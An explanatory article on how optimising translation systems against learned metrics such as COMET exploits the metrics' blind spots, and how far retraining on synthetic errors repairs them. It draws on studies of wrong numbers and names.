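# Optimising against learned evaluation metrics: when scores stop tracking quality, and whether synthetic data can repair them

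## Learned metrics, and what happens when systems are chosen or trained to score well on them

A learned metric is a model trained on human judgements to score the output of another system. In machine translation, the standard example, a system translates German sentences into English, people rate thousands of the translations, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. The network can then score a new translation in a fraction of a second, while a professional translator would need minutes. Researchers have also built learned metrics for image captions and summaries, and the reward models that companies use to train chatbots work on the same principle.

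Because learned metrics' scores take little effort to produce, developers can use them to improve a system as well as to evaluate it. They can generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, or train the system to produce outputs that score well. Up to a point this makes the outputs better. Past that point the score may keep rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation. A popular remedy is to create bad outputs of the kind that scored too well, give them low labels, and train the metric on them too. How much this can help depends on where the metric's errors come from, which in turn depends on how the metric is built.

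### Ratings, a language model and a regression

In translation, most training data for learned metrics come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks are the field's main competition. In direct assessment (DA), one of two kinds of rating WMT has collected, a rater scores a whole translation from 0 to 100. DA is cheap and covers nearly 50 language pairs, but *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the raters as generally non-expert and the scores as noisy, since people use the scale differently. The usual remedy is to z-normalise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

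Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) costs more because professional translators mark errors and class each one by type and severity. Each error adds a fixed weight to the total, so lower totals are better. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights at 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to count as a translation. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment (usually a sentence), so totals run from 0 to 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart.

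How translations rank can depend heavily on the kind of rating used. Freitag and colleagues had professionals use MQM to re-rate ten sets of English-to-German translations from WMT 2020, three by humans and seven by machines. The three human translations took the top three places, although WMT's own 0–100 ratings had put one of them last. A metric that reproduced the WMT ratings perfectly would have reproduced that mistake, so the scores a metric learns to predict already differ somewhat from quality.

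Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, describe a design that is still recognisable in newer metrics. COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that has already learned to fill in masked words. This model converts the source sentence, the candidate translation and a human-made reference translation into three vectors, $s$, $h$ and $r$. COMET then joins $h$ and $r$ to their element-by-element products and differences ($h \odot s$, $h \odot r$, $|h-s|$, $|h-r|$), and a small network maps the whole lot to a single number. Training adjusts the weights so as to minimise the mean squared error

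$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(s_i,h_i,r_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the human rating of example $i$. A metric that does without the reference and scores a translation from the source text alone is a quality estimation (QE) metric. Google's MetricX family follows the same plan at a larger scale. MetricX-24 fine-tunes a language model with 13 billion parameters on DA ratings and then on a mixture that is mostly MQM. Its successor, which *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents, puts a regression layer on top of the open model Gemma 3 12B and predicts both MQM scores and scores from ESA, a newer scheme in which raters mark the errors and then give an overall grade.

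That squared error is averaged over the training set, so if a type of mistake appears in only one training example out of ten thousand, the network can misjudge it every time and the loss will hardly change. The metric then has a blind spot, a type of error that it fails to penalise or penalises too little. Gaps in the data can also make a metric penalise too much. *Penalizing Length* (2025) notes that metrics trained mainly on machine translations often score human translations too low, and it investigates whether a shortage of long, error-free examples leads MetricX-24 to treat length itself as a sign of error.

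### Correlation as validation

Researchers validate a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements on outputs that it did not see in training. The 2019 WMT procedure, which Rei and colleagues used for COMET, took pairs of translations of the same source whose DA scores lay more than 25 points apart, and counted how often the metric put the pair in the same order as the raters (concordant) or failed to (discordant):

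$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant}-\text{discordant}}{\text{concordant}+\text{discordant}}.$$

On English-to-German translation, the MQM-trained version of COMET scored 0.398, compared with 0.248 for BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference. These scores mean that COMET ordered about 70% of the pairs as the raters did, and BLEU about 62%. This was a real improvement, but COMET still misordered about three pairs in ten, even though the procedure had already excluded the close calls.

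Metrics have improved since, but they are still judged in much the same way. WMT (2026) ranked entries to its score-prediction task by their correlation with human ESA scores, for single segments and for whole collections of text, and also had entrants run their metrics on "challenge sets". The best metric can differ between segments and collections. In the previous year's round, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments.

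A high correlation shows that the metric works on translations like those in the test. COMET did not exist at the time of WMT 2019, so nobody who entered a system had searched for translations it would score highly, and the test covered ordinary translations with ordinary mistakes. Searching for high scores produces different translations, in which errors that are otherwise rare can be common. The correlation is also a poor measure of how heavily a metric penalises such errors. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) retrained COMET to penalise wrong numbers and names more heavily, and its average correlation with human scores of whole systems stayed within 0.006 of the original.

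### How people optimise against a metric

The simplest method is reranking, or best-of-n, which means generating *n* candidates, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. With a QE metric, this needs only the source text and is often called QE decoding. Leading systems currently use variants of this method. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generated a pool of candidates for each segment and had language models compare them in pairs in a round-robin vote, in all 23 translation directions of the competition.

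Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around the lack of a reference in a cleverer way. A reference-based metric cannot score candidates for a new text, because no human has translated it yet. MBR decoding lets other outputs of the same system stand in for the missing reference. In the notation of Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of candidates, $\mathcal{Y}$ a set of sampled "pseudo-references", and $u(h,y)$ the score that the metric gives candidate $h$ when $y$ serves as the reference. The chosen output is

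$$h^*=\underset{h\in\mathcal{H}}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}u(h,y).$$

The selected translation is the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the other translations the system might have produced, with similarity measured by the utility metric $u$. Often the same samples serve as both the candidates and the translations they are compared with, so 100 samples require 10,000 comparisons for a single sentence. The method assumes that a good translation has many near neighbours among the samples while mistakes are scattered, and it works only as far as $u$ can distinguish a mistake from a harmless difference in wording. Amrhein and Sennrich found cases where selection with COMET produced translations with wrong numbers even though most of the samples had them right.

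This matters because selecting outputs with a learned metric does improve translations. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) tested MBR decoding with learned metrics and had nine professional translators mark the results under MQM. They preferred the translations selected using BLEURT, a learned metric, to those from beam search, the standard method of searching for the output to which the translation model assigns the highest probability.

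Instead of choosing among finished outputs, a developer can change the system. Here the metric's score becomes a reward and training aims to maximise its expected value,

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[u(x,h)\bigr],$$

where $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the system's distribution over outputs for the input $x$. In REINFORCE, the classic algorithm, the system samples an output, the metric scores it, and an update makes that output more probable if the score was above some baseline and less probable if it was below. Reranking can pick a flawed output only when one happens to be in the pool. Reward training can make the flaw more frequent with each update.

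When the trained system is a language model, the field calls the metric a reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two are nearly the same thing but that researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other, with cross-field citations making up fewer than 10% of the papers cited. BLEURT has been used as both. It began as a metric, which WMT evaluated by correlation, and other researchers then tried it as a reward.

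Systems can also be optimised against a metric more slowly, without any search. A team that tries twenty versions of its system and keeps the one with the best COMET score has done best-of-20 selection, and a research community that copies whichever system leads the leaderboard is selecting in the same way. Metrics go through a similar selection process. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) shows that WMT's standard way of comparing metrics favours adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) over fluency (whether it reads well), so metrics that also favour adequacy rank higher. One defence is to stop relying on automatic scores for important decisions. For its 2026 translation task, WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every submitted system, without automatic scores being used to eliminate any beforehand.

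### The score after optimisation

When Minimum Bayes Risk decoding selects outputs with a utility metric, that metric and others like it overestimate the quality of those outputs. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call this "metric bias" in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

In a recent experiment, Soetedjo and colleagues sampled 256 candidates per sentence from a small English-to-German translation model and chose among them by MBR decoding with COMET. The COMET score rose by 8.0 points over the baseline. COMETKiwi, a QE relative of COMET, rose by 4.9 and BLEURT by 3.3, while BLEU fell by 0.5. The gains in COMETKiwi and BLEURT aren't independent confirmation that the translations got better, because both metrics have similar architectures to COMET and are trained on similar ratings, so they may well share its errors. BLEU is too crude for its fall to show that the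 translations got worse.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared, sentence by sentence, two ways of raising the COMET score of a 7-billion-parameter translation model on English to Chinese. One was to replace it with the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the other was to keep the small model and pick among 20 candidates by MBR decoding with COMET. With the larger model, COMET and chrF (a metric of character overlap with the reference) moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. With MBR decoding, that share fell to around 63%, and many more sentences improved on COMET while getting worse on chrF. A good paraphrase can lower chrF, so this alone would be weak evidence, but the same distortion appeared when human scores replaced chrF. Selecting with a different metric, BLEURT, also inflated COMET scores, though less.

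Filtering training data with a metric distorted the scores less than MBR decoding did. Pombal and colleagues trained models on 80,000 examples selected with a QE metric from a pool of 10 million. Each model did best on the metric used to select its data, but nearly all the metrics, including lexical ones, scored it above a model trained on randomly chosen data.

### Goodhart's law and its two mechanisms here

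The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern in the data tends to break down once policymakers use it to steer the outcome. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains how this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Two of them matter most for learned metrics.

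Regressional Goodhart, the selection of measurement error, occurs with any imperfect metric. If the score is quality plus random noise, a candidate with a very high score is probably good but has probably also been helped by the noise, so its quality will be lower than its score. This is fairly benign, since the candidate with the higher score still has the higher expected quality.

Exploiting a metric's blind spot is a case of extremal Goodhart. Selection pushes outputs into a region where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds, either because the metric learned that relation from too few observations or because the relation is different there. A higher score in this region can mean a worse output. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

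The remaining variants are causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how reward and quality diverge during optimisation, illustrates the causal variant with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to use length as a cue, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The adversarial variant requires an agent with its own goals, such as a company that tunes its system to a leaderboard.

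Whether optimisation stops helping or does harm depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ an independent discrepancy, and follow the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of options as $\alpha$ shrinks. If both are normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy exponential, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there under further optimisation, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so the correlation among the top options turns negative and further optimisation does harm. By their rule of thumb, even a measure that correlates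 at 0.99 with the goal would not justify keeping less than the top 14% of options in that setting, whereas best-of-100 sampling keeps only the top 1%.

### A toy example

Suppose a metric gives each candidate a score $S=Q+E$, where $Q$ is the candidate's quality and $E$ is the metric's error, and both are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Score and quality then correlate at about 0.71. Since $Q$ and $E$ have the same distribution, half of any given score is quality on average. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of about 3.55 and so an expected quality of about 1.77. A random candidate would average zero on both, so selection improves quality, but by only half as much as it raises the score. Within the top 1% of candidates by score, the correlation is only about 0.30, so selecting by a metric can still help even when the metric loses much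 of its correlation with quality among the selected outputs.

Now add a blind spot. Let 1% of candidates carry a flaw that gives them a quality of −3 and a score of 6. An ordinary candidate scores above 6 about once in 90,000 draws, so for practical purposes a flawed candidate wins whenever the pool contains one. If $p$ is the flawed share and $m_n$ the expected quality of the best-scoring of $n$ ordinary candidates, the expected quality of the pick is

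$$(1-p)^n\,m_n-3\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr].$$

| Candidates | Expected score, no flaw | Expected quality, no flaw | Expected quality, 1% flawed | Expected quality, 0.1% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −1.25 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −3.00 | −1.05 |

When 1% of candidates are flawed, the quality of the pick peaks at nine or ten candidates. At around 40, the pick is no better than an ordinary candidate drawn at random, and at 100 it is far worse. A developer who watches only the score will notice nothing wrong, because the pick's expected score rises from about 2.5 at ten candidates to 5.1 at 100. Validation would hardly have revealed the problem either, since the flaw lowers the rank correlation τ on a random sample of candidates only from 0.50 to 0.47.

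Suppose next that retraining the metric corrects the scores of nine in ten flawed candidates, so that only 0.1% of all candidates still combine low quality with a score of 6. With 100 candidates, quality recovers to about 1.3, but with 1,000 it falls to about −1.05. Quality now peaks at about 60 candidates instead of nine or ten, and selection becomes no better than a random pick at roughly 540 instead of about 40. In this model the repair delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, because if any share of candidates remains flawed, the chance that the pool contains at least one of them approaches certainty as the pool grows.

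The model understates what repairs can achieve because it assumes that retraining corrects a flawed candidate's score completely or not at all, whereas a real metric may come to score the whole class somewhat lower. If every flawed candidate (still 1% of the total) scored 3 instead of 6, one of them would win about 12% of the time at 100 candidates, down from 63%, because the best ordinary candidate would usually score higher. But the model is also too optimistic in holding the share of flawed candidates fixed, since reward training can raise it.

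### Synthetic examples, and how to tell whether they worked

The ratings that a metric learns from contain few examples of its blind spots, almost by definition. Automatically generated adversarial examples can fill this gap. Developers identify a fault, use rules to introduce it into existing translations, give the damaged translations low labels, and add them to the training data. The method is cheap because no human rates the damaged text, but this also means that the labels are guesses at what a rater would have said.

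There are two ways to set the label. Juraska and colleagues assign it directly on the MQM scale for MetricX-24. Random target-language words and fluent sentences unrelated to the source both get 25, the worst score. A truncated translation gets between 5 and 25, and one missing only its final punctuation mark gets 1. They also add exact copies of the reference, labelled with a perfect 0, so that the metric learns from good examples as well as bad ones. Amrhein and Sennrich instead change a digit or a letter in a name, then subtract a fixed penalty of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 from the original translation's human rating, a z-normalised DA score. The label still reflects the translation's other merits and faults, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

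The proportion of synthetic data also varies. Synthetic examples made up roughly a tenth of Amrhein and Sennrich's training data. Juraska and colleagues settled on a ratio of 1 to 100 for each type of fault in the first stage of training and 1 to 5,000 in the second.

After training, the easiest check is whether the metric now penalises new instances of the errors it was trained on. Juraska and colleagues built a test set from later WMT data, pairing each damaged translation with an undamaged one, and counted how often the metric scored the undamaged version higher. The same rules had produced the training examples, so a high count could mean that the metric recognises what those rules produce but not the real errors they imitate. For example, text cut at random by a script may not resemble the omissions that a translation system makes.

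The effect on other errors is harder to determine. The metric may have become stricter on related errors that nobody wrote a rule for, stayed just as lenient, or started to give lower scores to correct translations that resemble the synthetic ones. Checking correlation on ordinary outputs gives some protection against the third possibility but very little information about the first two.

Both kinds of check use a fixed set of translations, collected without reference to the repaired metric's remaining mistakes. The toy example suggests that a repair can hold at 100 candidates and fail at 1,000. To test whether a repair survives renewed optimisation, developers have to repeat the reranking, MBR decoding or reward training with the repaired metric, optimising at least as hard as before, and ask people to rate the resulting translations.

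## COMET and wrong numbers: a translation metric retrained on synthetic errors

In 2022 Amrhein and Sennrich applied most of this procedure to COMET. They used MBR decoding to choose translations by COMET score and found that many of the chosen translations contained wrong numbers or misspelled names. They then retrained COMET on synthetic examples of these errors and ran the decoding again. They measured how well the numbers and names matched in the new translations, but did not ask people to rate them. Retraining improved the match, but most of the gap to ordinary beam search remained.

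### Searching for the blind spot

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two translation models, one from German to English and one from English to German, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each test sentence they drew 100 samples, with the model picking each word at random in proportion to its probability. The same samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. These samples contain more mistakes than beam search output, including errors that were rare in the metric's training data, so they are useful for finding the metric's blind spots.

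The test sentences, about 1,000 in each direction, came from WMT 2021 and had two human translations each. The experiment used two versions of COMET, one trained on DA ratings and the other on MQM ratings. Neither had been trained on the test sentences. For comparison, Amrhein and Sennrich ran the decoding with BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts shared words.

A first side-by-side reading of the outputs turned up errors in numbers and names. One German sentence says that someone named Green left a band in 1970. Decoding with chrF++ kept the year, but decoding with COMET chose a translation with 1980 instead. In another sentence, the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, became "Tebboene".

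To find out how common this was, they extracted the numbers from each source sentence and its chosen translation with a script. If $P$ is the share of numbers in the translation that also occur in the source, and $R$ the share of numbers in the source that also occur in the translation, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For names, they compared the chosen translation with a human reference, using software that recognises people's names. The table gives the scores in percent, with the retrained metric in the last row.

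| Translation chosen by | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translator | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with COMET (DA) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
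| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |
| MBR with retrained COMET (DA) | 92.65 | 90.17 | 66.48 | 60.48 |

The MQM-trained COMET did worst in every column. The DA-trained version scored below both BLEU and chrF++ everywhere except on German-to-English names, where it beat BLEU by 0.19 points. The name columns are useful for comparing methods but not for counting errors, since even two human translations matched each other at only 74% to 78%.

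F1 also falls when a translation has "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. Mismatches that were not errors made up about 3% of numbers, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. The rate of genuine errors varied much more, from 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++ to 7.2% with the DA-trained COMET and 16.6% with the MQM-trained one.

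That last figure makes the MQM version look worse at detecting wrong numbers than it is. COMET was not designed to compare candidates with faulty samples, so Amrhein and Sennrich also picked, from the same 100 samples, the one each metric scored closest to the two human translations. The MQM version's F1 on numbers rose from 82.35 to 91.35 into English and from 77.10 to 86.01 into German, so much of its trouble with numbers came from the pseudo-references. The DA version's F1 barely changed (90.34 to 90.83, and 89.14 to 88.79). Its number errors persist even when it has correct translations to compare with, so they are clearer evidence of a weakness in the metric itself. The DA version was also the one COMET's developers recommended at the time, and the one Amrhein and Sennrich went on to repair.

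### What a wrong number costs

A bad candidate can win even if the metric does penalise its error, as long as the penalty is smaller than the effect of harmless differences between candidates. Amrhein and Sennrich measured the size of the penalty with what they call an MBR-based sensitivity analysis. They took a human translation $h$, made a single change to get $h'$, and computed how far the average score against the 100 samples moved:

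$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\bigl[u(x,h',y)-u(x,h,y)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of samples and $u$ the COMET score. Each change to a number added, deleted or substituted one digit, or replaced the whole number. The same changes were made to names, with letters in place of digits, and to ordinary nouns for comparison.

On average, a changed number lowered the score by 0.037, a changed name by 0.068 and a changed noun by 0.232. COMET's scores are on the scale of z-normalised ratings, so a wrong number lowered the score by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. Some of the difference between numbers and nouns is expected, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a non-word that looks wrong on its own, while changing 1970 to 1980 produces another plausible year. But replacing a whole noun with another real noun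 still lowered the score by 0.320 into English and 0.347 into German, while replacing a whole number reduced it by only 0.064 and 0.040.

Swapping one correct human translation for the other changed a sentence's score by an average of 0.111, up or down. A harmless difference in wording thus had about three times the effect of a wrong number, so a candidate with the wrong year could easily outscore a correct one because of its phrasing. BLEU showed the opposite pattern, with larger drops for numbers and names than for nouns. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that this is because the samples use various nouns for the same thing but nearly all contain the same number or name, so changing a noun often doesn't reduce word overlap.

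These results seem to conflict with a test at WMT 2021, in which COMET usually scored a correct human translation higher than one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich reply that the candidates in a real pool have many different faults, which the metric has to weigh against each other, and that the pool rarely contains a perfect translation alongside variants that differ from it in only one respect. A metric can therefore rank matched pairs correctly and still give the highest score to a candidate with wrong numbers during optimisation.

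They also checked whether poor pseudo-references caused the low penalties, by applying the changes to beam search output and scoring it against the two human translations. All the penalties grew, to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns, but a changed noun still lowered the score about five times as much as a changed number. MBR decoding therefore made COMET's insensitivity to changed numbers worse but was not its only cause.

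### Retraining on synthetic errors

Translations with wrong numbers might have been too rare in the training data for COMET to learn from. Amrhein and Sennrich started from the ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, about 640,000 examples in many languages. They copied each translation between German and English that contained a number or a name, and made one randomly chosen change to the copy: they added, deleted or substituted a digit in a number or a letter in a name, or replaced a whole number. They left out swaps of whole names and all changes to nouns. This gave about 61,000 new examples.

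Amrhein and Sennrich trained a new version of COMET with each of their three penalties (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, subtracted from the original translation's rating) and repeated the sensitivity analysis on all three. The table shows the average change in score against the 100 samples. The last two columns are for a control candidate that copies the source sentence untranslated.

| Version of COMET | Numbers | Names | Nouns | Untranslated copy, German to English | Untranslated copy, English to German |
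|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 | −0.593 | −1.449 |
| Penalty 0.2 | −0.047 | −0.069 | −0.219 | −0.778 | −1.513 |
| Penalty 0.5 | −0.219 | −0.198 | −0.279 | −0.471 | −1.142 |
| Penalty 0.8 | −0.393 | −0.343 | −0.337 | −0.306 | −0.852 |

With the largest penalty, changing a number lowered the score more than ten times as much as before, and more than changing a noun did. But substituting a single digit still lowered it less than substituting a letter in a noun. If not for that result, a developer who had run only this test might have concluded that the blind spot was gone.

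Repeating the decoding gave a less favourable result. With the 0.8 version as the utility metric, F1 for numbers rose from 90.34 to 92.65 into English and from 89.14 to 90.17 into German. This closed about 41% of the gap to beam search into English and 16% into German. For names, it closed about 18% of the gap into English and 40% into German.

Beam search is a hard baseline to match because it doesn't have to choose among random samples. BLEU and chrF++ were used to choose from the same 100 samples as COMET, and Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that the retrained metric still cannot beat them. In their figures, however, the retrained COMET wins two of the eight comparisons, beating chrF++ on German-to-English numbers (92.65 to 91.22) and BLEU on German-to-English names (66.48 to 65.14). The original COMET was already ahead of BLEU on those names, so retraining reversed only one result. It closed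 65% of the gap between the original COMET and the better of BLEU and chrF++ for numbers into English, but only 24% into German. For names, it closed 51% of the gap into English and 76% into German.

The sensitivity analysis may have looked so much better because it used the same kinds of errors as the training data, introduced one at a time into good translations. Sampled translations contain errors that the rules didn't imitate, such as missing numbers, and they also differ from each other in wording. The noisy pseudo-references also weakened the new penalty. With human translations as references, the retrained metric subtracted 0.657 for a changed number, close to the 0.8 in the training labels, but with samples as references it subtracted only 0.393.

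Correlation with human ratings barely changed. In the two translation directions that Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair, it fell slightly, from 0.972 to 0.963 into German and from 0.998 to 0.997 into English. A team choosing its metric by correlation would have had no reason to switch to the repaired one.

More synthetic data didn't help either. Amrhein and Sennrich raised its share to 25%, 40% and eventually 100%, keeping the penalty at 0.8. The metric's sensitivity to numbers and names, relative to nouns, was best at the original 10% and declined as the share rose. They attributed the decline to training data with too few correct numbers to contrast with the wrong ones.

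### Where the repair spread and what it may have damaged

The training data contained misspelled names but no swapped ones, so swapped names test whether the repair carries over to a related error. Under the original COMET, swaps had the largest penalty of any name error, at 0.122 into English and 0.103 into German. The 0.8 version raised these penalties to 0.267 and 0.271, so the repair did carry over to some extent. But the penalties for adding or substituting a single letter grew more, to between 0.322 and 0.547, so the repaired metric penalised a misspelled name more than the wrong name.

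The figures for untranslated copies are more worrying. When the "English translation" was the German source sentence, the original COMET lowered the score by 0.593, but the 0.8 version lowered it by only 0.306. The 0.8 version lowered the score by 0.547 when one number was replaced in an otherwise correct English translation, so it penalised a single wrong number more than a failure to translate at all. With human translations in place of the samples, the penalty for untranslated copies also shrank, from 0.472 to 0.234. This may be because a copy of the source keeps every number and name intact, and the new training examples tie a translation's score to whether its numbers and names are correct.

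This could be chance, because Amrhein and Sennrich report one training run per penalty and the version with a penalty of 0.2 was stricter on copies than the original. They also compared the retrained versions with the published COMET rather than a new one trained the same way without synthetic data, so retraining alone may explain some of the differences. Still, the penalty for copies falls steadily in both translation directions as the penalty for number and name errors rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and a later experiment with different synthetic data showed a similar loss.

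### Four explanations

The rarity of wrong numbers in COMET's training data explains much of the original fault. Adding examples made COMET far more sensitive to them, so the model was able to learn the distinction. Rarity does not explain why the benefit stopped growing at 10% synthetic data, or why decoding again with the retrained metric only partly undid the damage.

Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that XLM-RoBERTa, the language model inside COMET, may represent different numbers almost identically because many of them fit the same masked gap in a sentence. Fine-tuning might then struggle to distinguish them. They cite research showing that such models are bad at guessing how many legs a bird has, but this is rather indirect evidence. Their sensitivity figures are better evidence. All four kinds of number error carried the same penalty in training, yet after retraining, a substituted digit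 lowered the score by 0.305 for translation into English, while a replaced number lowered it by 0.547. If the labels were equal, the difference must come from how easily the metric can detect each change, and a number with one digit substituted is probably the hardest to tell from the original. The training settings also limited how much the language model could change, because they froze it for the first of two passes through the data and froze its word embeddings throughout. More thorough fine-tuning might have made the metric more sensitive to wrong numbers.

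Another possibility is that COMET learned its leniency from people. If raters overlook a wrong digit or forgive a misspelled name, a metric trained to predict their ratings should do the same. Amrhein and Sennrich raise this possibility but leave it for later work. *REBEAL* (2026) gives figures from MQM data in which professional annotators marked name errors as a separate category. They rated 19.0% of these errors as major for English to Russian and 38.2% for Hebrew to English, but all fifteen for English to Spanish. If the rest were minor, the usual weights of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one give an average penalty per name error of about 1.8 points in the Russian data and 2.5 in the Hebrew, on a scale that runs to 25.

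So a metric that predicted the ratings perfectly would still penalise errors in names fairly mildly. That can't fully explain COMET's scores, because COMET took off nearly four times as much for a changed letter in a noun as for one in a name, and raters would hardly treat a typo in a noun as the more serious error. It is also unclear whether better raters would help. When both versions of COMET had human translations to compare with, the one trained on professional MQM ratings was slightly better on numbers in translations into English but worse in translations into German.

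The uniform penalty is the easiest of these to change. A misspelled surname, a price that is off by a factor of ten and a date that is off by a day all incurred the same 0.8 penalty, although some of these errors would matter much more to readers than others. Sensitivity was also still rising between penalties of 0.5 and 0.8, and Amrhein and Sennrich didn't try anything higher. A larger penalty might have closed more of the gap, but perhaps also made the metric even more lenient towards untranslated text. They say that other ways of creating or using synthetic data may work better.

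### Did later metrics close the gap?

All of this concerns one metric and one language pair, with translation models that were modest even in 2022. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) tried the repair again on a larger scale. They trained COMET on 950,000 DA ratings covering 32 translation directions, then trained another version with 40% synthetic data containing errors in names and numbers. They compared this with repairs that gave COMET more information instead of more examples. One version received each translation's BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs. Another received a tag for each piece of a word, marking whether it matched the reference.

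They evaluated the results on human ratings and on two challenge sets. DEMETR consists of 31,000 English machine translations, each paired with a copy containing one inserted mistake. *ACES*, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) assembled after the COMET study, covers 68 kinds of error, from changed characters to mistakes that require real-world knowledge to detect. The table gives rank correlations τ, where 0.196 means the metric put about 60% of pairs in the right order and 0.875 means about 94%.

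| Version of COMET | Human ratings | DEMETR | ACES | ACES, untranslated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.321 | 0.875 | 0.196 | 0.709 |
| With 40% synthetic data | 0.322 | 0.873 | 0.263 | 0.580 |
| With BLEU and chrF scores as inputs | 0.323 | 0.912 | 0.164 | 0.618 |
| With word-level tags | 0.334 | 0.924 | 0.198 | 0.686 |

The synthetic data made no difference on DEMETR but helped on ACES, including on errors that the synthetic examples didn't contain, such as added text. But on text left untranslated, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 85% to 79%, the largest loss of any version. Amrhein and Sennrich's control moved in the same direction with different synthetic data and a different test, so the side effect is probably real.

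The word-level tags test the idea that COMET represents different numbers too similarly, because they mark mismatches directly instead of relying on the language model to detect them. The tags beat synthetic data on DEMETR and on human ratings but made almost no difference on ACES. This is mixed support at best, and the averages cover all kinds of error, not just wrong numbers. Glushkova and colleagues did not use any of their metrics to select translations, so we can't tell from their results which version would have been most reliable under MBR decoding.

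The most optimistic report is *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023), in which COMET's own developers presented a successor with up to 10.7 billion parameters that scores a translation and marks its errors. They trained it on about a million DA ratings and 176,000 examples with MQM-style error marks, including DEMETR and synthetic hallucinations (output with no basis in the source). They then swapped a number or a name in translations where the metric had found no errors.

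The larger model marked no error in 2.9% of the translations from Chinese with swapped numbers, but it marked at least one in every such translation from Hebrew. When names were swapped, it marked no error in about 7% of translations from either language. The median score fell by around 20 points out of 100 for both kinds of error. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the weakness Amrhein and Sennrich found appears to be fixed, and suggest that the bad translations in the training data may have fixed it. The drop in score is better evidence than a correct ordering of pairs, because a 20-point penalty can outweigh many differences in wording. But xCOMET also has a much larger language model than COMET and is trained on marked errors, so the synthetic examples may not be the cause of the improvement.

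Planted errors in otherwise clean text are also easier to find than real ones. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, Lavie and colleagues compared the errors marked by automatic systems with those marked by human annotators, on long and deliberately difficult texts. The larger xCOMET reached an average F1 of about 13%, while a second human annotator reached 47%. These figures cover every kind of error in 16 language pairs, some of them far from xCOMET's training data, so they are limited evidence about numbers in German. Even so, they make it hard to infer from the planted swaps that xCOMET would catch most wrong numbers in practice.

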